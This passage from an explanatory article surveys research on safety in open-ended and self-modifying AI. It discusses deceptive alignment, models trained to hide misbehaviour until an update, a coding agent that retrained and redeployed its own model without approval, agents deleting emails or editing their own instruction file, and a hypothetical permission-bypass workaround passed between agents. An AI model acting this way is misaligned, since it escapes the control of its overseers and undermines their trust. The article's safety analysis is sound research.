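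The result is hard to apply to neural networks. It assumes an agent that has an explicit utility function and plans perfectly, and trained networks are not built like this. Everitt and colleagues also use a narrow definition of self-modification, which excludes ordinary learning algorithms because a single fixed rule maps their experience to actions. By that standard, a network such as Hope, which rewrites its weights by a fixed formula, does not modify itself.

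The proof also shows only that the agent will keep its current goal, which may not be the one its designers intended. If they gave it the wrong goal, the reasoning in the top row still applies, and it gives the agent a reason to resist correction by people as well as its own changes. An agent that protects its goals like this would fail a test of teachability.

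## The argument that open-ended systems give up control for creativity

An acceptance test needs a measure of success, but an open-ended search may have no measure that covers everything its designers want. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argued in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that this makes such a search hard to control, because the freedom that lets it find unexpected solutions also lets it find harmful ones. Clune and Lehman had both worked on POET, so they were not opponents of the method.

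They illustrate the tension with two imaginary societies that want the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything. In the other, a central agency decides what each scientist works on and what they may tell each other. The free society will probably get the technology sooner, but it may also publish instructions for making a weapon.

### Three levels of incentive

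Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what the designer wants, what the search rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. Their main example is evolution, which they treat as if a designer had set it up to produce beneficial intelligence.

| Level | Meaning | In evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | What the designer wants | Beneficial general intelligence |
| Explicit incentives | What the search rewards | Survival and reproduction |
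| Agent incentives | What the agents pursue | Food, sex and other human desires |

Engineers training an image classifier want accuracy and reward accuracy, so the ideal objective and the explicit incentive nearly coincide. The two can still diverge in ordinary training. For example, a robot vacuum rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its bag and collect the same dirt for ever. In an open-ended search the gap between them is wider by design, because the reward is a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. Survival and reproduction have no obvious connection with intelligence, yet rewarding them eventually produced it. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of such a search to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but does not choose the products.

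Another gap opens when the agents themselves can learn. Hunger led our ancestors to eat enough when food was scarce, but in rich countries more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation. The same desire now serves survival less well because the environment has changed.

### When outgrowing the incentive is good

Alignment researchers usually regard such gaps as failures. Their standard example is a superintelligent machine that turns the planet into paperclips because its designers told it to make as many as possible. The machine might understand that the goal is trivial and pursue it anyway, since being good at reaching goals does not determine which goals an agent has. The usual remedy is top-down, with designers specifying the right objective and making the agent's incentives match it.

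Ecoffet and colleagues reply that much of what people value about humanity exists because human incentives differ from evolution's. People use birth control, make art and build institutions for justice, and a society organised only to maximise reproduction would abandon most of this as wasteful. If a search rewards only something crude like survival, its designers may want the agents to develop goals beyond that reward. Tying the agents firmly to that reward would prevent this.

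The human example offers only limited reassurance. It shows that agents can come to pursue goals other than the one a search rewarded, but this helps the designer only if the new goals happen to be closer to what the designer wanted. Human evolution is also a single case, and people who judge its outcome good are using values that evolution gave them. Ecoffet and colleagues note that a good outcome would be more likely if moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively correct, were true, because capable agents might then reason their way to the same values as people. Philosophers still dispute moral realism, and even if it is true, an agent could know what is right without caring about it.

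Attempts to steer biology have had mixed results. Breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations, so people can sometimes reshape what an open-ended process has produced. But cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they were meant to solve.

### Learning algorithms with objectives of their own

For self-modifying networks, the agents' own incentives matter most, because an outer loop that shapes a learning algorithm may also give it something to pursue. Ecoffet and colleagues took this part of their scheme partly from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), who set out the problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. By their definition, an optimiser searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches for weights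 with a low loss. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it searches for nothing, so it is not an optimiser. If gradient descent finds a network that itself runs such a search, that network is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective it uses is its mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".)

Programmers choose the loss or reward but not the mesa-objective. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for reaching a door, and all the doors in its training mazes are red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward in training, so the reward cannot be used to distinguish them. In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, the first agent goes to the door and the second goes just as competently to the chair.

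Learned optimisers such as VeLO are not mesa-optimisers in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because engineers build them to optimise. RL² comes closer, since its network had to find its own way of learning what earns reward in each maze. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues considered this kind of research the nearest to producing mesa-optimisers. Many learned inner loops probably do not qualify. The simplified AutoHebb rule, for example, responds to external feedback and has no evident goal of its own.

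In an analysis they called speculative, Hubinger and colleagues also describe deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser works out what training rewards and earns that reward only until it expects training to end. Whether this happens depends partly on whether gradient descent corrects the network's objective before the network understands what training rewards. Memory that lasts between episodes makes deception more likely, because the network can build on its earlier reasoning faster than small weight updates change its objective. Most of the self-modifying networks described so far reset after every episode and so lack such memory, but continual learning requires it. Their inner loops also keep changing weights after the outer loop has stopped, when gradient descent can no longer correct a bad objective.

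### What experiments have found since

Later experiments have confirmed that agents can learn the wrong goal and pursue it competently, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives the example of an agent that should find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes, an agent that always heads for the corner earns about 99% of the possible reward, so ordinary training does little to change its behaviour. The proposed remedy is an adversary that picks mazes with high regret, meaning a large difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent earns. The adversary moves the cheese out of the corner until the agent learns to look for the cheese itself. Agents trained this way misgeneralised less often, though some still did. This result supports open-ended methods, since one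 of their main components is a program that keeps finding environments an agent cannot yet handle.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied agents that learn one goal after another. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze. Twelve of the agents had one goal, and 96 had two in succession. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first. Training had not determined these choices, so they could have been erratic. Instead, a single score $s$ for each object described an agent's choices well:

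$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, for example, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

After the second stage of training, the agents kept their goals from the first, even for features that the second stage did not reward. When both goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned to value the new feature much less, so reversing the order of the stages could change what they ended up pursuing. In a system that never stops learning, early goals might likewise outlast the training that produced them.

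This is evidence of lasting, unintended goals, but not of mesa-optimisation. Brown and Young observed only the agents' choices, and an agent can behave as if it had a goal without running any internal search. The agents also did not modify themselves, since an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changed their weights. Brown and Young also built a model with only a few variables that predicted the agents' preferences from their training history, including for kinds of training the model had not been fitted to. The agents' behaviour in new mazes was therefore unintended but largely predictable.

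### From novelty to a failed certificate

Sheth and colleagues argue against one-time safety checks largely because nobody can predict what an open-ended system will produce. Guidance that works at first may fail once the system and its environment have changed, and the system's values may drift. Small early differences can also grow until nobody can reproduce a result or trace its cause.

They illustrate these risks with incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent. One OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after its working memory filled up and it lost an instruction to ask first. Another reportedly set up a nightly job that added instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks. Neither agent was open-ended, and the evidence is anecdotal, but the nightly job is a simple case of a system altering the mechanism meant to guide it.

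The formal argument starts from the Hughes definition. Let $M_t$ be what an observer has learned by time $t$, and let $h$ be the harm an artifact causes. The observer's estimate of the risk from a later artifact is

$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t]$$

An artifact is acceptably safe if this estimate is at most some threshold $\varepsilon$. Certification fails if, for some times $t < t' < t^*$,

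$$R_t(A_{t'}) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \varepsilon$$

The novelty condition guarantees that less predictable artifacts will always follow, so Sheth and colleagues infer that the observer cannot anticipate whether later ones will be safe.

This inference needs another premise, because novelty concerns prediction errors, not harm. A system could compose ever more surprising melodies, none of which harms anyone. The novelty condition would then hold forever, but $h$ would always be zero and certification would never fail. Sheth and colleagues concede that alignment "is not derivable from novelty and learnability alone" because it also requires a standard of human values, and the same is true of risk.

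A system can be novel in some ways and predictable in others. An amateur playing a chess program, for example, cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Hughes and colleagues describe AlphaGo similarly, as making surprising moves that still beat the best professionals. A one-time certificate can stay valid for a system that produces endless novelty, provided that harm depends on something that remains predictable.

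However, a chess program is predictable in this way because it has a fixed goal and can only move pieces. Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems have no fixed goal to stabilise them, so their predictability has to come from limits on what they can do. POET is harmless whatever it invents, because it can only vary its obstacle courses, but the same limit will eventually stop it from inventing anything new. Certificates are therefore easiest to give to systems with little room for creativity, which supports the claim by Ecoffet and colleagues that creativity and control are in tension.

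The formula for failed certification also leaves out the most dangerous case. Both of its risk estimates use what the observer knows at time $t$, so the observer can already see that the later artifact is too risky and refuse to certify it. It would be worse if the artifact looked safe at time $t$ and turned out not to be:

$$R_t(A_{t^*}) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{but} \quad R_{t^*}(A_{t^*}) > \varepsilon$$

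A simpler argument against one-time certification is that small risks add up, even if the artifacts aren't novel. If each artifact has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, people might accept the risk from one of them. But 1,000 independent artifacts have a 63% chance of causing serious harm at least once. A system that runs indefinitely needs either a risk per artifact that keeps shrinking or checks that continue for as long as it runs.

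*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a society of self-modifying AI agents cannot keep evolving in complete isolation without becoming less safe, because information about safety constraints inevitably decays in a closed loop. People can avoid this decay by supplying feedback from outside, as the paper recommends. It also seems avoidable in some closed systems, because a rule that the agents cannot overwrite will survive, although they may come to interpret it differently.

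### The case for building safety in

Hughes and colleagues accept that open-ended systems bring serious new risks, but they consider open-endedness essential to superhuman AI. Such an AI would have to discover things that no person knows, and they doubt that anyone could efficiently collect the data for this in advance. The AI would have to propose explanations, test them and build on the results, as a scientist does. Hughes and colleagues also think people will need open-ended discovery to manage the dangers of superhuman AI.

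Hughes and colleagues think each exchange of knowledge between people and AI is a chance to add safeguards. When AI systems build on their own discoveries, limits on exploration could keep them from dangerous actions. The systems could explain their discoveries to people, or have teaching as their goal. They could also help people guide the search by pointing out surprising results that may be important. Governments would have to adapt their rules quickly. Because components that are safe separately can be unsafe together, the researchers also want safety measures that get stronger with each new problem.

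Hughes and colleagues argue that human understanding is part of open-endedness itself. If discoveries become too complex for people to follow, they are no longer learnable, so the system is no longer open-ended for human observers. But learnability requires only that a longer history reduce prediction error, so a fall from 10 to 9.9 would count, even if people still could not tell whether a discovery was dangerous. A system can also keep running after people can no longer follow it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a superhuman AI with a better memory might still judge itself open-ended at that point, and they want human observers to take priority for this reason.

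Hughes and colleagues disagree with Sheth and colleagues mostly about timing. Sheth's group wants people to address the risks before deploying open-ended systems widely, whereas Hughes's group wants safety and capability research to proceed together, because the right safeguards may depend on the system's design. Their positions are otherwise close. Hughes's group says nobody should try to build a system that still has these problems, and Sheth's group does not want broad limits on development.

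Some of the researchers who described these risks are now building self-improving AI. According to The Next Web (2026), Clune and Tim Rocktäschel, one of Hughes's co-authors, are among the founders of a company led by Richard Socher. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune argues that someone will invent the technology anyway and that its benefits are more likely to outweigh its risks. His argument may be a reason for careful people to take part, but it does not show that they can control the result.

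### Proposed safeguards

Sheth and colleagues suggest restricting the search by keeping exploration close to behaviours already known to be safe and limiting how much each artifact can differ from the last. The search will run out of new things to find unless newly accepted behaviours then count as safe. But if they do, a system that moves 0.1 units at a time can be 10 units from its starting point after 100 steps, so the check at every step has to be reliable.

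Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark for the related problem of finding as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that makes a robot crash into a wall. This is hard because search algorithms usually learn which regions are dangerous by entering them.

Other proposals concern oversight. Sheth and colleagues describe lightweight monitors that screen every artifact and pass suspicious ones to more capable supervisors. A fixed monitor will eventually be given artifacts unlike any it was designed for, so they suggest overseers that evolve with the system and may also be open-ended. By their own argument, a single check could not certify such an overseer either. Ecoffet and colleagues want automatic methods for interpreting networks, because an open-ended search may invent architectures faster than people can study them.

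Sheth and colleagues believe that safety, speed and novelty form an impossible triangle, in which improving any two must make the third worse. This is plausible as long as the safety tools stay the same, because people need time to inspect new things. But it is too strong as a general law, because a better automatic monitor could improve safety without reducing speed or novelty.

Ecoffet and colleagues also want to measure how far people can steer a search. In one proposed experiment, a controller receives an exact description of the behavior the designer wants and learns to set the search's rewards so that the resulting agents behave that way. Nobody can yet describe human values this exactly, but the experiment would show whether steering is possible even with a perfect description.

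They also propose running a search for a while, copying its state, and continuing the copies with different random seeds to see how far they diverge. The same experiment could test the premise missing from the argument about certification. If the copies produced very different inventions but similar amounts of harm, novelty alone would be a poor reason to distrust an early safety check. If the harm varied as widely as the inventions, an early check would be of little use for predicting later harm.

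## What happens to safety training when weights keep changing

Developers test a language model's safety before release on the assumption that its weights will then stay frozen. But safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and accept correction, changes the same weights that store the model's knowledge of grammar and mathematics. A later update made for a different purpose can therefore accidentally undo part of that training.

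Safety training appears to weaken when models train on their own output. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that every model in one set of tests became less safe after training on data it had generated, and that the loss built up gradually over successive rounds. An agent that set its own training tasks also became less safe in most risk categories. SEAL similarly trains on examples it writes itself. Its outer loop rewards a self-edit only for improving task performance, so it would not penalize one that made the model less safe.

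### One update after the test

More thorough testing before the weights start to change cannot establish that a model will stay safe afterwards, at least when testers can only ask questions and read the answers. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*. In their setup, a model passes the test if it never gives any of a list of forbidden answers to particular questions, and it is robust if it would still pass after one step of gradient descent on a given set of training examples. They showed that passing the test does not imply robustness, and that no number of questions can show whether a model is robust. The theorem holds for practically any list and any set of examples, including harmless ones.

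The reason is that different weights can compute the same answers and yet respond differently to training. Take a network with two weights, which multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. In a balanced network, both weights are 1. In a lopsided one, $w_1$ is 10 and $w_2$ is 0.1. Both networks return whatever number they receive, so no question can tell them apart. Suppose that any output above 2 is forbidden, and that both networks now train on a harmless example in which the right answer for the input 1 is 1.5. With squared error and a step size of 0.02, the weights of the balanced network both rise to 1.02, and its output for the input 1 becomes 1.04. In the lopsided network, $w_1$ hardly moves but $w_2$ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, so the output jumps to 3. (The formal definition of robustness is stricter, since it requires the model to stay safe at every step size. With a step size of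 1, the balanced network would output 4 and fail too.)

The proof does the same with matrices. It inserts an invertible matrix $A$ between two layers, which leaves the output unchanged:

$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 A^{-1})(A W_1)\,x$$

In the example, $A$ is the number 10. A large network allows so many choices of $A$ that Bakman and colleagues could pick one for which a single training step makes the network give a forbidden answer they had chosen.

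This proves that such models can exist, so the researchers trained two language models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to behave well at first and badly after one small update on 32 harmless examples. The table gives the smaller model's percentage of safe responses to a standard set of harmful requests, with and without this training.

| Data used for the single update | Ordinary model | Fragile model |
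|---|---|---|
| No update | 97.5 | 95.4 |
| The 32 general instructions used in the special training | 97.3 | 8.5 |
| Other instructions from the same collection | 97.3 | 9.4 |
| Instructions from a different collection | 98.7 | 22.3 |
| Mathematics problems | 97.5 | 92.3 |

After the update, the fragile model also revealed information it had previously withheld, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 54.9% to 6.2% because it began answering dishonestly. Mathematics problems, which least resembled the examples in the special training, barely triggered the changed behavior.

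Bakman and colleagues also report that the capacity to hide bad behaviour increases with model scale, but they tested this only on the 3-billion-parameter model. They attached adapters (small sets of extra trainable weights) of four different sizes and counted how many random sequences the model could keep hidden until an update. The number rose roughly in line with the number of trainable weights. This agrees with a second theorem, in which the amount of hidden misbehaviour can grow in proportion to the network's spare parameters, but it doesn't show whether a bigger model with ordinary training hides more.

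The work also does not show how often ordinary updates do harm. The ordinary models in the experiment stayed safe after the same single step, and the researchers do not claim that such extreme fragility arises without deliberate training. They think milder forms may occur naturally, for example after many harmless updates. The theorem also applies only to testers who see a model's answers but not its weights. Someone who has the weights can update a copy and test the result, but this covers only the updates they think to try.

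Some systems already update their weights for every request. In test-time training, a model takes a few steps of gradient descent before it answers, then goes back to its original weights. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that adapting smaller models to the user's prompt alone weakened their refusals, while the largest models tested barely changed. This damage cannot build up when the weights reset after each answer, but it can when a system saves its new weights and keeps using them.

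### An agent that retrained the model it ran on

In the experiments on updates, people decided to train the model. In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* described a coding agent that made this decision without being told to.

Irregular, an AI security company, ran two copies of a model from the same stored weights. One copy powered a coding agent, and the other powered an application that the agent had to maintain. The application was supposed to translate plain-language requests into kelp, a query language Irregular had invented, but at first it got none of the test queries right. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, and some evaluation and training tools, and it could deploy a new model.

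The agent traced the errors to the shared model, fine-tuned a copy and replaced the original with it. From then on, both the application and every new instance of the agent ran on the fine-tuned model.

Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had access to training tools and weights, and less often when there was a clear fix in the application's own code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training. They were less reliable at completing the whole update.

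None of this suggests that the agent wanted to change itself. Fine-tuning is a sensible fix for a model that has never seen the language it has to write, and the agent had the tools to do it. The problem was authorisation. Irregular points out that training a model and deploying one may each be legitimate engineering, but together they can produce a lasting change that nobody approved.

Retraining a model to fix one problem can also change its behavior well beyond that problem. In Irregular's experiments, a retrained model could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the source, and an agent's retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. Testing only the kelp queries would not have revealed either effect. Every service and agent that used the shared model inherited both.

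Here, each agent that chooses a repair runs on weights that the previous agent trained, unlike in the sessions where a model rewrote its weights without gradients. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bad habit could pass from one agent to the next. In its hypothetical example, a coding agent finds a workaround that bypasses a permission, earns a high score for the finished task and saves the workaround as a reusable skill. A later model that trains on the agent's work may then pick up the habit, even if somebody has deleted the skill. An evaluator that counts finished tasks and ignores permissions will keep favouring such changes, so Gong and colleagues want the test that decides which changes are kept to include security checks.

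Irregular recommends that operators decide in advance whether an agent may change the model at all, and that someone evaluate and approve any new model before it goes into service. Evaluating a new model is hard because the full effects of training are difficult to determine.

### Measuring drift

If a model gives harmful answers 0.4% of the time before an update and 0.9% afterwards, the update may have changed the model, or the difference may be noise, because models answer differently each time and the AI systems that grade them make mistakes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that most studies of drift do not report enough information to distinguish the two. Kaplan uses "disposition" to mean a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown.

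In his test, a model answers the same questions before and after a change, and another language model classifies the answers. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tests whether the model declines chances to expand its resources or influence beyond what its task needs. Two more sets test whether it accepts human oversight and refuses harmful requests.

Before measuring any drift, Kaplan ran a null test in which an unchanged model answered every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On the self-interest questions, it was typically about 3 percentage points. It reached statistical significance in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance at the usual 5% level.

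The smallest drift that the instrument can detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions. With 30 questions, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the good answer and between 6.5 and 11 points for models whose answers varied more.

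Kaplan then trained two small open models on 6,000 medical questions each, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it answers, and he tested it with this reasoning on and off. Llama 3.1 8B has no such reasoning phase. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in each model's share of good answers to the self-interest questions, compared with the same model trained only on correct medical advice.

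| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful advice gave answers that looked the same as those of the model trained on correct advice. When reasoning was turned off, the same weights gave 30 points fewer good answers. The model's activations also shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice rose, so training had changed the model and reasoning was hiding the change in its answers. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler text still hid some of it, perhaps half as much, and nobody has fully explained why. The model's written reasoning was about as well behaved as its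 answers, so it does not seem to have been plotting.

A company that tests a model with reasoning on and then turns reasoning off to save money may deploy a model whose behavior it never tested. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

The detection limit creates another difficulty for a system that changes continually. If each update lowers the system's score for good behaviour by one point and the test can detect only drops of three points or more, comparing each version with the one before will usually find nothing, even though the system will have lost 20 points after 20 updates. Testers therefore also need to compare every version with the original.

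The instrument also leaves unclear how much harm ordinary updates do. After training on correct medical advice alone, Qwen refused 78.6% of harmful requests, down from 87.1%. This 8.5-point drop would be worrying if real, but it may be noise, because with only 35 questions in this set the smallest detectable drift was between 11 and 23 points. The study also induced its drift deliberately, in two small models, and measured it with questions that look like tests. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could make any measurement of this kind unreliable. Kaplan found no sign that this had affected his results, though he could not rule it out.

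### Choosing what the model trains on

Measurement finds drift after it has happened. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, try to reduce it beforehand by leaving out the training examples that do the most damage. For each example $i$, with input $x_i$ and target answer $y_i$, they compute the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly that example pulls on the weights:

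$$G_i = \lVert \nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i; \theta) \rVert$$

Researchers fine-tuned two safety-trained models on sets of 3,000 examples, chosen in different ways from a harmless collection of 15,000. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests and how much of their original safety margin they kept. The margin measures how safe a model stays after small random changes to its weights.

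| Examples | Qwen2.5-7B, harmful requests met (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, margin kept (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests met (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, margin kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.1 | 100 | 3.2 | 100 |
| Largest gradients | 18.4 | 62.2 | 15.1 | 72.2 |
| Random choice | 12.7 | 72.6 | 9.8 | 78.0 |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8 | 83.4 | 4.9 | 87.6 |

The examples with the largest gradients were mostly questions with very short target answers, which conflicted with the models' tendency to write at length. Training on them moved the models back towards their state before safety training. Bach and colleagues suspect that such examples reverse some of the changes that safety training made, but their direct evidence, based on the directions of the gradients, is weak.

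Training on examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety even better. After four tasks in a row, a third model, Qwen3-4B, complied with 3.0% of harmful requests if it had trained on examples with small gradients, 6.0% if their gradients were near the median and 11.8% if the examples were chosen at random. Across the three models, choosing small gradients over median ones lowered average task performance by between 0.8 and 1.9 points. This loss is small, but it is relative to choosing median gradients, not to ordinary fine-tuning.

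The method slows the drift but doesn't stop it, since even the median examples more than doubled Qwen2.5-7B's compliance rate. It also needs a program outside the model to compute the gradients and discard examples. In a system like SEAL, that filter would have to stay outside the model's control. The filter can't be applied to a model that writes new values directly into its weights, because such a model uses no training examples.

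### When the learning rule changes too

Nearly all of this evidence concerns models whose weights changed while the learning rule stayed the same. Bakman's, Kaplan's and Bach's groups all used a form of gradient descent that people had fixed, and Irregular's agent fine-tuned its model with the training tools it was given. Gong and colleagues distinguish systems that only carry changes forward from systems that also modify how they generate, judge or accept later changes, and note that many current systems only carry changes forward.

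The distinction matters because the proposed safeguards assume that the learning rule stays fixed. A trial update on a copy is informative only if the real system will learn the same way the copy did. Even a change in step size can determine whether a model stays safe. In Bakman and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model stayed safe after a step of size 0.0001 but broke down after one of 0.001. Hope computes its own learning rates as it processes text, so a tester who tried one step size could not assume that the network would keep using it. Selecting examples by their gradients has the same weakness, because the size of a gradient predicts the damage only if the rule for turning gradients into weight changes stays the same.

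There is very little direct evidence about what happens to safety training in systems that change their learning rule. Researchers have mostly judged the self-referential matrices and Hope by accuracy, perplexity or game scores. doubleAI lets an agent change a network's update rule during training, but the gains it reports are in algorithms and mathematics.

Wang and colleagues' toy experiment on teachability doesn't fill the gap, because it varied only how long a classifier trained. They add that a system could keep learning from corrections but treat each one as an isolated exception, so that none had any general effect. They want developers to publish how well a self-modifying system still responds to correction, alongside the usual results on its behaviour, and to say whether the system can edit the gate that approves its changes.

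A more direct experiment would run a safety-trained, self-modifying language model on a long stream of harmless text. At intervals, researchers would measure its refusals and how much a fixed set of corrections still changes its behaviour. A second copy would read the same text and change its weights too, but with the parts that control its learning frozen. If the first copy lost more safety than the second, the extra loss would come from changing the learning rule. *VisionHOPE* made the same kind of comparison in its freezing tests, but measured only accuracy on photographs.
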